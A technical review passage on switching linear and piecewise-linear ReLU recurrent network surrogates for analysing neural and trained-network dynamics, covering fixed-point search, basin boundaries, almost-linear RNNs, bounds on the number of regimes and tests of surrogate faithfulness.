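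The second dataset contains 58 neurons recorded over 50 trials while monkeys judged the direction of moving dots. The gpSLDS fitted to it had two regimes separated by a clear boundary. The model's confidence was low in regions without trajectories, which an analyst could treat as a warning not to interpret the dynamics there.

For trained networks, the main obstacle is that the memory needed grows exponentially with the number of latent dimensions. Hu and colleagues say that fits with more than three dimensions are difficult, and the three-bit flip-flop task needs at least three, one per bit. The fitting method also tends to underestimate uncertainty, so a narrow uncertainty range is weaker evidence than it appears.

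The rSLDS can also switch too often. Słupiński and Lipiński tested it on recordings of dancing honeybees, which turn left, turn right or "waggle" rapidly. The rSLDS broke the waggle into many short segments. On the last three recordings, it labelled 37% of steps correctly with their first initialization, barely better than random guessing among three movements. They added a variable that sets each regime's duration when the regime begins, which raised the figure to 85%. On all six recordings the improvement was smaller, from 40% to 62% with their second initialization. A minimum duration would suit a network with distinct phases, but it could keep a flip-flop surrogate from switching immediately when a pulse arrives.

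### Mixing several linear maps at once

In *Decomposed Linear Dynamical Systems (dLDS) for learning the latent components*, Mudrik, Chen and colleagues (2022) object to the assumption that only one regime applies at a time. A recording may contain several groups of neurons that change their behaviour independently, and a switching model then needs a regime for every combination of the groups' modes. Five groups with three modes each would require 243 regimes, although 15 components could describe each group's modes separately.

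In their model, each step uses a weighted sum of matrices from a shared dictionary:

$$x_t = \Bigl(\sum_m c_{m,t}\, f_m\Bigr) x_{t-1}.$$

The matrices $f_m$ are fixed, while the weights $c_{m,t}$ change with time. A penalty keeps most of the weights at zero, so only a few matrices act at any step. If one weight is 1 and the rest are 0, the model is an ordinary switching system. Gradual changes in the weights give smooth transitions. In the continuous-time version, scaling up all the weights makes the state follow the same path faster, so fast and slow versions of a movement can share one set of matrices.

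The model is incomplete as a surrogate, though, because Mudrik and colleagues infer the weights from the trajectory, and the equation does not specify how they depend on the state. To run the surrogate from a new starting point, an analyst would have to add a rule for the weights, which would serve as the switching rule. The weighted sum of matrices is also hard to interpret from its components. Unless the matrices share eigenvectors, the eigenvalues of the sum are generally not the weighted sums of their eigenvalues, and two decaying components can combine to give growth.

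### An argument from the number of regimes

Researchers often use a fitted rSLDS to support a claim about how a system works. Yin, Guan and colleagues (2025) used one in *Duration-modulated neural population dynamics in humans during BMI controls* to argue that the motor cortex receives outside input during a movement. Their two participants, who had lost the use of their hands, moved a cursor through electrodes in the brain. In "ballistic" trials, the cursor reached its target in 0.43 seconds on average for one participant and 0.79 for the other. In "sustained" trials, a less sensitive cursor made the same movement last about 2 seconds.

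The activity changed rapidly at the start of a movement and then barely changed until the cursor arrived. Yin and colleagues asked whether an autonomous system, one that runs from its starting state without further input, could produce both kinds of trial. They reasoned that such a system would need at least three regimes, one for the initial burst and a separate steady regime for each kind of trial. If two regimes were enough, the remaining differences between the trials would have to come from inputs.

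Yin and colleagues fitted models with 1 to 16 regimes and 2 to 20 latent dimensions, and settled on two regimes in three dimensions. In both kinds of trial, one regime covered the burst and the other the steady phase. Adding regimes made little difference to how well the model decoded movement direction or predicted the next observation. It did increase the share of the changes in activity that the model's dynamics explained, with the largest gain from one regime to two. They chose two regimes because that number clearly scored best on how consistently trials switched between regimes. They concluded that the remaining differences probably came from inputs.

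The fit supports a division into two phases, but it is much weaker evidence against a third regime, because the consistency score penalizes the model that the autonomous account predicts. The score is high when each trial visits several regimes but all trials are in the same regime at the same time. If the two kinds of trial had different steady regimes, they would disagree throughout the steady phase. If there were equally many trials of each kind and every trial spent half its time in the initial burst, a perfect three-regime model of this kind would score 0.13 by the published formula, applied to all trials together. A two-regime model that treated both steady phases as one would score 1, the maximum. A fairer test would be to check whether the two kinds of trial use different regimes in the three-regime fit.

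The prediction test is not very sensitive either. Yin and colleagues divided the recordings into 10-millisecond steps and smoothed them with a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 100 milliseconds. This makes neighbouring steps so similar that almost any model can predict one from the other. Rollouts of half a second or more would be a harder test.

Even if two regimes are enough, the differences between trials need not come from inputs. Yin and colleagues observed that steady-phase states cluster more tightly in sustained trials, and took this as a sign of input. An attractor without input could produce the same pattern, because longer trials have more time to converge. With a time constant of 0.5 seconds, 67% of an initial displacement remains after 0.2 seconds but only 4% after 1.6 seconds. Unrecorded neurons could also carry a persistent signal for the trial type. This signal would count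 as input to the recorded neurons, but the motor cortex as a whole could still be autonomous.

Yin and colleagues have other evidence, including neurons whose responses to the same target differed between the two kinds of trial, mostly in the steady phase. The rSLDS was meant to rule out a nonlinear autonomous explanation, but it cannot do so on its own. Researchers could test how reliable the argument is on trained networks, whose inputs are known. One network could perform both kinds of trial from its starting state alone, while another received a sustained input during the movement. If the same fitting procedure yielded two regimes for both networks, the number of regimes could not be used to tell whether a system receives input.

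## Recurrent networks that are already piecewise linear

Some recurrent networks are already switching linear systems, so they need no approximation, unlike the networks with curved updates discussed so far. These networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

### On/off patterns as regimes

A standard design is the piecewise-linear recurrent network. In the literature on it, $z$ stands for the state and $h$ for a constant vector:

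$$z_t = A z_{t-1} + W \max(0, z_{t-1}) + C u_t + h.$$

The diagonal matrix $A$ carries over part of each unit's own value, $W$ connects the units, and $C$ brings in the input. Call a unit "on" when its value is positive and "off" otherwise. Let $D$ be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. Then $\max(0, z_{t-1}) = D z_{t-1}$, and the update becomes

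$$z_t = (A + WD)\, z_{t-1} + C u_t + h.$$

This equation is exact for every state with that on/off pattern. Each pattern therefore defines one regime, and the signs of the units determine which regime applies. A network of $M$ units has up to $2^M$ regimes, which is 1,024 for ten units and about $10^{15}$ for fifty.

The eigenvalues of $A + WD$ describe the dynamics throughout the regime, whereas those of a tanh network's Jacobian are reliable only within some unknown distance of the expansion point. The dynamics are also continuous across the border between two regimes, which an rSLDS does not guarantee. The unit that switches has value zero at the border, so it contributes nothing whether it counts as on or off. Neighbouring regimes have similar matrices because switching unit $j$ changes only column $j$.

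The input matrix $C$ is the same in every regime, so a given pulse always shifts the state by the same amount. Any difference in the pulse's lasting effect comes from the recurrent dynamics on later steps.

### Real and virtual fixed points

Without input, each regime has one candidate for a fixed point,

$$z^* = (I - A - WD)^{-1} h,$$

provided that the inverse exists. The candidate is a fixed point of the network only if its signs match the pattern in $D$. Otherwise it lies outside the regime whose equation produced it, and Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues, in *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training*, call it virtual.

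Take a network with one unit,

$$z_t = 0.5\,z_{t-1} + \max(0, z_{t-1}) + h.$$

Its slope is 1.5 when the unit is on and 0.5 when it is off, so the candidates are $-2h$ and $2h$.

| Constant | Candidate of the "on" regime | Candidate of the "off" regime |
|---|---|---|
| $h = -0.2$ | 0.4: real, unstable | −0.4: real, stable |
| $h = +0.2$ | −0.4: virtual | 0.4: virtual |

With $h = -0.2$, every state below 0.4 settles at −0.4 and every state above 0.4 grows without limit. With $h = +0.2$, the network has no fixed point, and every state eventually grows. Starting from −2, the state goes to −0.8, −0.2, 0.1, 0.35 and 0.725. While it is negative, it approaches the virtual point at 0.4, but once it crosses zero it enters the other regime, where it moves away from the virtual point at −0.4. A virtual point can therefore affect the motion within a regime even though it is not a fixed point of the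 network.

As $h$ rises through zero, the two real fixed points meet at the border and disappear in a border-collision bifurcation. When $h$ is just above zero, a state at zero moves by only $h$ per step, so the standard numerical search would return a slow point there.

Training can cause such events, because gradual changes to the parameters can abruptly change the set of fixed points. Eisenmann and colleagues prove that when a stable fixed point undergoes a border collision, the gradient of the loss vanishes for starting states that lead to that point. The gradient becomes infinite when a stable point moves off to infinity as one of its eigenvalues reaches 1. Vanishing and infinite gradients can both disrupt training.

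### Exact search for fixed points

For a small network, an analyst can solve the fixed-point equation for every on/off pattern and discard the virtual solutions. Unlike the standard search, this method needs no speed threshold and can't get stuck in local minima. But each extra ReLU doubles the number of equations.

Eisenmann and colleagues reduce the work with an algorithm called SCYFI, which starts from a random pattern and solves for its candidate. If the candidate is virtual, the algorithm next tries the pattern given by the candidate's signs. It restarts from another random pattern when it finds a real point or reaches a limit on the number of tries. Without the limit, the search could cycle forever. In the one-unit network with $h = +0.2$, the "on" regime's candidate is negative, so the search moves to the "off" regime, whose candidate is positive, so it moves back.

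SCYFI can also find cycles by solving for a sequence of $k$ patterns at once. Eisenmann and colleagues trained a network with 20 ReLUs on the membrane voltage of a rodent cortical neuron, and the algorithm found a stable 39-step cycle that corresponds to the neuron's firing. Checking every possible sequence of patterns for a cycle of that length would be infeasible.

SCYFI returns points that are exact up to rounding, but it may miss some, because it is guaranteed to find them all only in the limit of many restarts. Tests of its speed are encouraging. In two-unit networks, the number of candidates it examined before finding a cycle grew roughly linearly with the cycle's length. In larger networks built around one known fixed point, the growth depended on the eigenvalues but was usually polynomial or slower.

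Eisenmann and colleagues prove that the search takes at most linear time, but their proof assumes conditions that imply $\lVert A\rVert + \lVert W\rVert < 1$. Every update then brings any two states closer together, so the network has exactly one fixed point, which an analyst could find just by running the network. The proof therefore does not cover networks with several memories, where a search is most useful.

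A guarantee for networks with several fixed points comes from Pals, Sağtekin and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data*. They consider continuous-time networks of $N$ units whose weight matrix has a low rank $R$, so that the noise-free dynamics settle into an $R$-dimensional subspace. Each unit's threshold cuts this subspace along a flat boundary, and $N$ cuts can divide it into at most

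$$\sum_{r=0}^{R} \binom{N}{r}$$

regions. With 100 units and rank 2, that is 5,051 regimes instead of $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$. Solving two equations in each regime then finds every fixed point. Pals and colleagues applied the method to a rank-2 network that had to remember an angle, and found an approximate ring of fixed points. For a given rank the cost is polynomial in the number of units, but it rises steeply with the rank. At rank 10, 100 units could still produce more than $10^{13}$ regimes.

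### Boundaries between memories

An analyst needs the boundary between the memories' basins of attraction, in addition to a list of fixed points, to determine which starting states lead to which memory and how large a disturbance a memory can withstand. This boundary is typically the stable manifold of a saddle, the set of states that converge to the saddle instead of to either memory.

Eisenmann, Brändle and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs*, construct a saddle's stable manifold one regime at a time. In the saddle's regime, the manifold is the flat surface through the saddle along the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues have magnitude below 1. Their algorithm samples points on this surface and runs the network backwards until the points enter neighbouring regimes. It then fits a new piece of surface to the points there, flat or curved depending on the local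 eigenvalues, and repeats.

Running the network backwards requires each state to have only one predecessor. The one-unit network meets this condition because both of its slopes are positive. In larger networks, the matrices of neighbouring regimes must have determinants of the same sign, and Eisenmann and colleagues add a penalty during training to encourage this. A network trained without the penalty may not meet the condition.

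They trained a 15-unit network with six ReLUs to choose between two options, and it stored each choice as a stable fixed point. These points were 0.34 and 0.32 from the boundary, so disturbances of about the same size could overturn either choice. A 25-unit network trained on a cortical neuron's voltage had a stable resting state and a 38-step cycle that produced spikes. The resting state was 1.2 from the boundary, while the cycle came no closer than 2.3, so a smaller disturbance could start the spiking than could stop it.

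The construction fails where chaotic dynamics fold the manifold into a fractal, and it can only include saddles that the earlier search found. Eisenmann and colleagues score a computed manifold by whether its points approach the saddle much more closely than random points do. On this scale, where 1 is best, the decision network scored about 0.95 and the neuron model about 0.76.

### The almost-linear network

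Exact regimes are hard to interpret if there are thousands of them. Brenner, Hemmer and colleagues (2024) limit their number by design in *Almost-Linear RNNs Yield Highly Interpretable Symbolic Codes in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*. Their almost-linear recurrent neural network (AL-RNN) applies the ReLU to only $P$ of its $M$ units and leaves the rest linear, so it has at most $2^P$ regimes, however many linear units it contains. The linear units provide extra dimensions for representing variables missing from the data and separating trajectories that would otherwise cross.

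Brenner and colleagues designed the AL-RNN to reconstruct a dynamical system from measurements. Its first few units represent the measured variables, and during training they are overwritten with real data at regular intervals. This keeps the gradients under control when the data are chaotic. After training, the network runs without this overwriting, so the tests evaluate its rollouts.

Each regime receives a symbol, and a trajectory becomes a sequence of symbols. A graph with one node per regime and an arrow for each transition then summarizes the network's behaviour. Brenner and colleagues prove three theorems that connect the sequence to the dynamics:

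1. A trajectory converges to a fixed point if and only if its sequence eventually repeats one symbol forever.
2. It converges to a cycle of $p$ states if and only if its sequence eventually repeats a block of $p$ symbols.
3. It stays irregular if and only if its sequence never becomes periodic.

The theorems apply to networks with constant input and bounded states. They exclude states exactly on a border and require that no regime has an eigenvalue of magnitude 1. The one-unit network with $h = +0.2$ shows why states must stay bounded. Its sequence eventually repeats "on" forever, but the state grows without limit and there is no fixed point.

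Like the Hartman–Grobman theorem, the eigenvalue condition excludes perfect integrators. Brenner and colleagues note that a trained network will almost never have an eigenvalue of magnitude exactly 1. But the theorems concern infinitely long runs, and a mode with an eigenvalue of 0.999 has a time constant of about 1,000 steps, so a constant symbol in a 25-step trial would not show that the state had come to rest.

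The AL-RNN gave very small models of two well-known chaotic systems. For the Lorenz system, it needed two ReLUs and three regimes. Two regimes contain unstable spirals, one for each lobe of the attractor, and the third contains a saddle that directs the state to one lobe or the other. For the Rössler system, one ReLU and two regimes were enough. The state spirals outwards in a plane until it enters the other regime, where it makes a half-turn out of the plane and back. Both models closely match piecewise-linear models that Amaral and colleagues built by hand in 2006.

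The Lorenz transition graph shows the central role of the saddle's regime. The Rössler graph explains less because it has every possible arrow between its two regimes, including from each to itself. It therefore permits any sequence of the two, and the explanation of the chaos is in the matrices.

These small models reproduce the general structure of the attractor but not its exact shape or timing. Adding ReLUs makes both more accurate. A larger model is not necessarily proportionally harder to interpret, because trajectories visit few of the available regimes. In a Rössler model with ten ReLUs, trajectories visited only 45 of the 1,024 possible regimes, and four of those covered 80% of the data.

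Brenner and colleagues also tried the method on recordings from people. An electrocardiogram needed three regimes, which covered the rising phases, the falling phases and the Q wave, a brief dip before the main spike of each heartbeat. Brain-imaging data were harder to model. Three ReLUs, which allow up to eight regimes, often reconstructed the data reasonably well, but with two the network could not reproduce the long-term activity, and the researchers had to reset it to the data every seven steps. They choose $P$ by adding ReLUs until performance stops improving, and acknowledge that there is no established way to tell whether a model of real data is minimal.

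### Where a task needs nonlinearity

The same design can show how much nonlinearity a task requires. *Uncovering the Computational Roles of Nonlinearity in Sequence Modeling Using Almost-Linear RNNs* (Brenner and Koppe, 2026) trained AL-RNNs on a range of tasks and varied $P$ from zero to the total number of units.

| Task | No ReLUs | With ReLUs |
|---|---|---|
| Classify film reviews as positive or negative | About as accurate as with 100 ReLUs | No significant gain |
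| Repeat a sequence of eight symbols after 200 steps | Above chance, but far from perfect | One is often enough for perfect recall; accuracy falls as more are added |
| Add two marked numbers in a long stream | Impossible | One reduces the error by orders of magnitude |
| Context-dependent integration | Chance level | One gives nearly perfect accuracy |
| Eleven cognitive tasks in one network | Two tasks solved | One improves nearly all the tasks |
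| Translate commands into actions (SCAN) | 20–30% of sequences correct | 32 in both encoder and decoder give over 99.9% |

The review classifier had one slow mode, which accounted for 98% of the variance of its states. This mode resembles the line attractor that Maheswaranathan and colleagues found in an LSTM. The classifier's recurrent part could be linear partly because it received word vectors that already separated words such as "good" and "bad". The result therefore concerns only nonlinearity in the memory.

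In the addition task, a second input channel marks the two numbers to be added. A linear network cannot solve this task because its output is a sum of the separate effects of its inputs, so a number's effect cannot depend on whether it is marked. In the trained AL-RNN, the marked inputs briefly moved the state into another regime, while a slow linear drift continued for the rest of the sequence. In the copying task, the network with one ReLU used one regime to read and reproduce the symbols and the other to store them.

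For context-dependent integration, a three-unit network built by hand shows what a single ReLU can do. Let $m_t$ and $c_t$ be the motion and colour streams, and let $k$ be 1 when motion is relevant and 0 when colour is. The units are

$$\begin{aligned} s_t &= s_{t-1} + q_{t-1} + \max(0, p_{t-1}),\\ q_t &= c_t - 2k,\\ p_t &= m_t - c_t + 4k - 2. \end{aligned}$$

As long as the two streams differ by less than 2, the context alone decides whether $p$ is on. When motion is relevant, $p$ is on and $s$ grows by $(c - 2) + (m - c + 2) = m$. When colour is relevant, $p$ is off and $s$ grows by $c$. The unit $s$ therefore keeps a running sum of the relevant stream, with a delay of one step.

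The two regimes differ in a single matrix entry, which changes the selection vector, the left eigenvector of the memory mode. In the order $(s, q, p)$, this vector is (1, 1, 1) when $p$ is on and (1, 1, 0) when it is off. Motion enters along (0, 0, 1) and colour along (0, 1, −1), so only motion reaches the memory mode when $p$ is on, and only colour when it is off. Mante and colleagues found this mechanism in trained tanh networks, but here it is exact. Both regimes have an eigenvalue of exactly 1, so the three theorems on symbol sequences do not apply to this network.

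Brenner and Koppe likewise found that their trained networks used different regimes for the two contexts. So did a network that modelled a rodent's choices and neural activity in a stimulus-selection task. In a network trained on eleven cognitive tasks, a single border between regimes separated several pairs of tasks that require opposite responses to the same stimulus. Sharing regimes helped most when data were scarce. With 20 examples per task, networks with one to eight ReLUs clearly outperformed both linear and fully nonlinear networks on most tasks, but with 500 examples the fully nonlinear networks did best.

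A fully nonlinear network sometimes did worse than a sparsely nonlinear one even on a single task. On SCAN, for example, accuracy fell to about 96% when all 128 units in the encoder and decoder were ReLUs. Brenner and Koppe attribute such losses to unstable training rather than a lack of capacity. A ReLU that stays on acts as a linear unit, and they found that units in fully nonlinear networks often ended up in this state. Training success is therefore an imperfect measure of what a task requires. If a network with one ReLU solves a task, one is enough, but a solution may exist even when training fails to find it.

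### How few regimes are enough

Tamura and Tanaka address this gap between what a small network can represent and what it learns in training. They start from their bound that a network needs at least one regime per isolated fixed point, because the linear equation $(I - A - WD)z = h$ can have only one isolated solution in each regime. Since $P$ ReLUs have at most $2^P$ activation patterns, a network with $Q$ isolated fixed points also needs at least $\lceil \log_2 Q \rceil$ ReLUs.

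The Lorenz system has three fixed points, so a model needs at least three regimes to reproduce them all, which is the number the AL-RNN has. The two-regime rSLDS that Linderman and colleagues fitted to the same system could reproduce at most two of the fixed points, even though its trajectories looked right.

Stable memories face a stricter limit on the number of ReLUs, because two regimes that differ only in whether unit $j$ is on cannot both contain a stable fixed point. The matrices of two such regimes differ only in column $j$, so by Cramer's rule coordinate $j$ of each regime's candidate fixed point is the same number divided by $\det(I - A - WD)$. At a stable point this determinant is positive, because it is the product of $1 - \lambda$ over the eigenvalues $\lambda$ of $A + WD$, which all have magnitude below 1. Two stable candidates would therefore have the same sign in coordinate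 $j$, but that coordinate must be positive in one regime and negative in the other.

The patterns of any two memories must therefore differ in at least two units. At most $2^{P-1}$ patterns of $P$ units can meet this condition, so a two-bit flip-flop with four stable memories needs at least three ReLUs, and a three-bit flip-flop with eight needs at least four. Each bound is one more than the base-2 logarithm of the number of memories.

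A lower bound does not guarantee that a network of that size can reproduce the full dynamics, or that training will find it. Tamura and Tanaka therefore train a large network first and then simplify it:

1. They train an AL-RNN with 20 units, ten of them ReLUs, and list the regimes it visits and those that contain fixed points.
2. They consider replacing a ReLU with a linear unit, which merges every pair of regimes that differ only in that unit. They reject the change if it would merge two regimes that contain different fixed points.
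3. They repeat this step for all permitted combinations of ReLUs, which form a tree of ever simpler descriptions, and select some of the simplest.
4. They copy the large network's weights, gradually make the selected ReLUs linear, and retrain. The loss rewards the smaller network for matching the large network's states and the signs of its remaining ReLUs.

Searching the tree takes about 0.2 seconds for ten ReLUs because it needs no training. But merging regimes on the graph changes their dynamics. When a ReLU becomes linear, the merged regime keeps the matrix for the case where that unit was on and loses the matrix for the case where it was off. Retraining is then needed to correct for this change.

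Tamura and Tanaka tested the procedure on two-bit and three-bit flip-flops with 200-step trials. Each channel received a pulse on 2% of steps, far less often than in Smith and colleagues' version. They excluded each channel from scoring on the step of a pulse and for the next three steps. The network needs this time because its input matrix is the same in every regime, so a +1 pulse displaces an output that is already at +1, and the dynamics must then bring it back. The resulting memories are stable points, unlike the marginally stable ones that co-training produced.

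An ideal $n$-bit memory, made of $n$ independent one-bit memories, has a fixed point at every combination of −1, 0 and +1, which gives nine points for two bits and 27 for three. The corners are the memories. The other five or 19 points are unstable, and Tamura and Tanaka call them saddles. They use the whole grid as a reference. The table compares networks trained directly with four or six ReLUs, networks simplified to the same size, and the large "parent" networks.

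| Result | Two bits, four ReLUs | Three bits, six ReLUs |
|---|---|---|
| Success, direct training | 48% | 29% |
| Success, merging and retraining | 92% | 78% |
| Reference saddles recovered, parents | 37% | 28% |
| Reference saddles recovered, direct training | 30% | 24% |
| Reference saddles recovered, merging and retraining | 55% | 41% |

A network counts as successful if, without input, it has exactly one stable fixed point near each memory corner and no other stable fixed points. This criterion does not require a particular number of regimes, correct saddles or a minimum task accuracy. The success rates therefore show that the procedure finds the right memories much more reliably, but not that every successful network is a minimal description of the flip-flop. The successful small networks generally made more errors on the task than their parents.

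They recovered only about half of the reference saddles, though still more than the other networks did. A missing reference saddle need not be a fault, since a network can move between memories in other ways. But an analyst cannot assume that a network with the right memories also has the reference saddles between them.

A control experiment supports the rule for choosing which ReLUs to make linear. Starting from the same parents, Tamura and Tanaka made the same number of ReLUs linear but used sets that the rule had not selected. After retraining without guidance from the parents' states, 92% of the selected two-bit networks succeeded, compared with 45% of the controls, and for three bits the rates were 97% and 23%. Rewarding networks for matching the parents' signs improved recovery of the reference grid, but retraining on the task alone gave the lowest task error.

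On chaotic systems, the benefit depended on the number of fixed points. Tamura and Tanaka used three versions of the Chua circuit, whose attractors have three, four and five scrolls and five, seven and nine fixed points, respectively. Success here required the correct number of both fixed points and visited regimes. The success rate rose from 23% to 82% for three scrolls and from 3% to 49% for four, but only from 3% to 8% for five.

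For the Dadras system, which has five fixed points, direct training never succeeded and the new procedure succeeded in 15% of cases. The smallest models of this system had six regimes, one more than the lower bound. Counting fixed points was a weak test here, because the retrained networks placed only 22% of the fixed points near their true positions.

The full procedure takes less computing time than training small networks until one succeeds, even including the 30 large networks that Tamura and Tanaka train first. For the three-bit flip-flop, they estimate that the procedure takes about 2 hours on average to reach its first success. Training small networks directly, starting from the minimum number of ReLUs implied by the large networks' stable points, would take about 7.5 hours.

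### Switching by the input

In a ReLU network the state selects the regime, but the input can do so instead. Foerster, Gilmer and colleagues introduced this design in *Input Switched Affine Networks* (2017). For a text model, each character has its own matrix and constant:

$$h_t = W^{(u_t)} h_{t-1} + b^{(u_t)}.$$

The network has no other nonlinearity, so for a given input sequence the final state is a sum of one term for the starting state and one for each input. The term for the input at step $s$ is $b^{(u_s)}$ multiplied by the matrices of all later inputs. An analyst can therefore calculate exactly how much each earlier character contributed to a prediction, without searching for fixed points.

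This design can solve a one-bit flip-flop with three regimes: set the state to +1, set it to −1, or leave it unchanged. This is consistent with the bound on regimes because between pulses every state is a fixed point and none is isolated. But a disturbance to the stored value persists, as it does on any line of fixed points. The flip-flop therefore needs a state-dependent rule only if its memories must be stable.

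Selective state-space models such as Mamba are related to piecewise linear networks. Eisenmann and colleagues describe state-space models as essentially linear recurrent networks with input gating and nonlinear readouts. The gates in selective models vary continuously with the input, so these models do not have a finite set of regimes.

### From exact regimes to an explanation

Knowing every regime of a ReLU network may not be enough to understand its computation, even when the network is very small. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on formal explanations of neural networks, published a collection of tiny trained models in its 2026 post *AlgZoo*. Some are ReLU recurrent networks that read a list of numbers and report the position of the second largest. The Center considers a version with 32 parameters, which has four units and reads three numbers, more or less fully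 understood. Despite substantial effort, it did not reach the same understanding of a version with 432 parameters, which has 16 units and reads ten numbers.

The number of regimes helps explain the difference. Over a whole run, the smaller network can have at most $2^{12}$ (4,096) sequences of on/off patterns, few enough to check one by one. The larger network's limit is $2^{160}$, or about $10^{48}$. It can reach only a fraction of these, but a useful account would still have to group them by what they contribute to the answer. An AL-RNN with few ReLUs makes that grouping easier by limiting the number of patterns from the start.

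This restriction is also the approach's main drawback, because the regimes are exact only for networks that are already piecewise linear, and GRUs are not. Brenner and Koppe use GRUs and LSTMs only as performance baselines. To apply these methods to a GRU, an analyst must first replace it with a ReLU network.

One way to study a GRU with an AL-RNN is to train the AL-RNN on the same task, but it may find a different solution from the GRU's, which is also the main objection to co-training. Another is to train the AL-RNN to reproduce the GRU's recorded states, much as Tamura and Tanaka's small networks learn from their parent networks. The AL-RNN would then be a fitted surrogate like an rSLDS, but its regimes would join without jumps and an analyst could compute its fixed points exactly. The analyst would still have to check whether the GRU has fixed points in the same places.

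## How faithful a switching surrogate can be

Checking whether an AL-RNN has the same fixed points as the GRU it imitates tests one kind of faithfulness. The word can mean at least four things:

1. *Same next state.* From the states and inputs that the network encounters, the surrogate moves to nearly the same next state.
2. *Same long-run behaviour.* Left to run, the surrogate visits the same parts of state space as the network, equally often and with the same rhythms.
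3. *Same fixed points.* The surrogate's fixed points have the same positions and stability as the network's.
4. *Same response to new conditions.* The surrogate reacts as the network does to inputs and disturbances that played no part in building it.

A surrogate used to explain a mechanism must usually respond to new conditions as the network would. Claiming that a saddle separates two memories, for example, means predicting what a push across the boundary would do. A surrogate that matched the network's next state for every possible state and input would be faithful in all four senses, but real tests cover only some states and inputs. The JSLDS's small errors, for instance, were measured on trials of the same kind as the training trials, so they are weak evidence about new conditions.

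A surrogate can match every recorded state and still respond wrongly to a disturbance. Suppose an analyst records the one-unit network $\tanh(2h)$ only on runs that start above zero. The surrogate $\tanh(2|h|)$ reproduces those runs exactly, however long they last. If a disturbance then moves the state to −0.5, the network settles at −0.957, while the surrogate returns to +0.957.

Matching a network's long-run behaviour is also not enough to make a surrogate faithful. Suppose a network's state circles at radius 1, and any deviation from that radius halves at every step. A surrogate that circles at the same radius and speed but reduces deviations by only 1% per step has the same long-run behaviour. But ten steps after a push to radius 1.5, the network's radius is 1.0005 and the surrogate's is 1.45.

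A surrogate can also be misleading even when its fixed points match the network's. Linearizing $\tanh(2h)$ at its three fixed points gives a surrogate with exactly the right fixed points and slopes, but it takes a pulse of 11.5 to flip a bit that the network flips with a pulse just above 1.92.

### What accuracy costs in regimes

If a network's update is smooth and curved, a linear regime is only approximately right, and greater accuracy requires more regimes. Taylor's theorem gives a rough price. Let $\beta$ be an upper limit on the size of the update's second derivative, which measures how sharply the update curves. If a regime is a ball of diameter $d$ and the analyst linearizes at its centre $c$, every state in it lies within $d/2$ of $c$. With the input held constant, the error is therefore at most

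$$\lVert F(h) - F(c) - J(c)(h - c) \rVert \;\le\; \frac{\beta}{2}\left(\frac{d}{2}\right)^2 = \frac{\beta d^2}{8}.$$

To guarantee an error below $\varepsilon$, the diameter can be at most $\sqrt{8\varepsilon/\beta}$. Covering a $k$-dimensional set of width $D$ then takes roughly

$$\left(\frac{D}{d}\right)^k = D^k \left(\frac{\beta}{8\varepsilon}\right)^{k/2}$$

regimes, a number that grows as $\varepsilon^{-k/2}$. Cutting the error to a quarter halves the diameter, which doubles the number of regimes needed along each dimension. With $k = 3$, a quarter of the error therefore costs eight times as many regimes.

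For the one-unit network, $\beta$ is about 3.08. Covering the interval from −1 to 1 takes 13 regimes for an error of 0.01 and 25 for an error of 0.0025.

The dimension $k$ is that of the set of states the network visits, and it can be much smaller than the number of units. A surrogate for a 100-unit network whose states stay close to a three-dimensional surface needs regimes only along that surface. If the regimes had to fill all 100 dimensions, cutting the error to a quarter would take about $10^{30}$ times as many. However, a surrogate with regimes only along the surface can fail after a disturbance, because a push can move the state to a place where no regime is accurate. The update can also be nonlinear in the input. An input that varies continuously can add a dimension to the set, whereas a pulse with three possible values at most triples the number of regimes.

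The estimate assumes regimes of equal size, but an analyst can use larger ones where the update is nearly linear. In one dimension, using the best line for each regime instead of the tangent halves the error bound. These refinements reduce the number of regimes but don't change how that number grows, unless the update is exactly linear in some directions. Those directions need no subdivision, so they don't count towards $k$.

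A trained AL-RNN can distribute its regimes in a similar way. The Rössler system has one nonlinear term, which acts when the trajectory leaves the plane of its spiral. Brenner and colleagues found that an AL-RNN with ten ReLUs used only four regimes in the plane and most of the others for the excursion out of it.

Halving $\beta$ also halves the bound, which is how co-training might reduce the error without adding regimes.

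### Comparing chaotic systems

The compounding bound shows that a small one-step error can still grow in a rollout. In a chaotic system it must grow, so even an excellent surrogate eventually fails a test that compares trajectories step by step. The Lorenz system's largest Lyapunov exponent is about 0.906 per unit of time, so a small error grows on average by a factor of $e$ every 1.1 time units. Two exact copies of the system that start one part in a million apart will have unrelated states after about 15 time units, or 1,500 steps of the usual length.

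Squared error can favour a surrogate that stays at the average state over an exact copy of the network. Once the copy's trajectory is unrelated to the network's, the expected squared difference between them is twice the variance of the state. The expected squared error of the constant surrogate is only the variance itself.

Brenner and colleagues therefore compare long runs by their statistics. To measure the *distance between attractor distributions*, they run both systems for up to 100,000 steps, discard the beginning and divide the space of observed variables into small boxes. If $p_i$ is the share of time that the true system spends in box $i$ and $q_i$ is the surrogate's share, the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

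$$D_{\text{stsp}} = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

The measure is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as the surrogate more rarely visits places that the true system visits often. With 30 divisions per dimension, a three-dimensional system needs 27,000 boxes. The number of boxes rises so fast with dimension that Brenner and colleagues used only eight divisions per dimension for a five-dimensional recording.

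The *distance between power spectra* compares rhythms. A power spectrum shows how much of a signal's variation occurs at each frequency. After smoothing the two spectra and scaling each to a total of 1, Brenner and colleagues compute the Hellinger distance

$$D_H = \sqrt{1 - \int \sqrt{P(\omega)\,S(\omega)}\,d\omega},$$

where $P$ and $S$ are the spectra of the true system and the surrogate at frequency $\omega$. They average it over the observed variables. The result is 0 for identical spectra and 1 for spectra with no frequency in common.

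The two distances detect different faults. A surrogate that moves round the right attractor at half speed has the right distribution but the wrong spectrum. Both distances can miss a reversal of direction. If two systems move round the same circle at the same speed, one clockwise and the other anticlockwise, they spend the same share of time in each region and have the same power spectra, so both distances are zero.

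Another check is to compare largest Lyapunov exponents, which measure how fast nearby trajectories separate. The exponent was 1.96 per second for Brenner and colleagues' three-regime model of an electrocardiogram and 2.19 per second for the recording.

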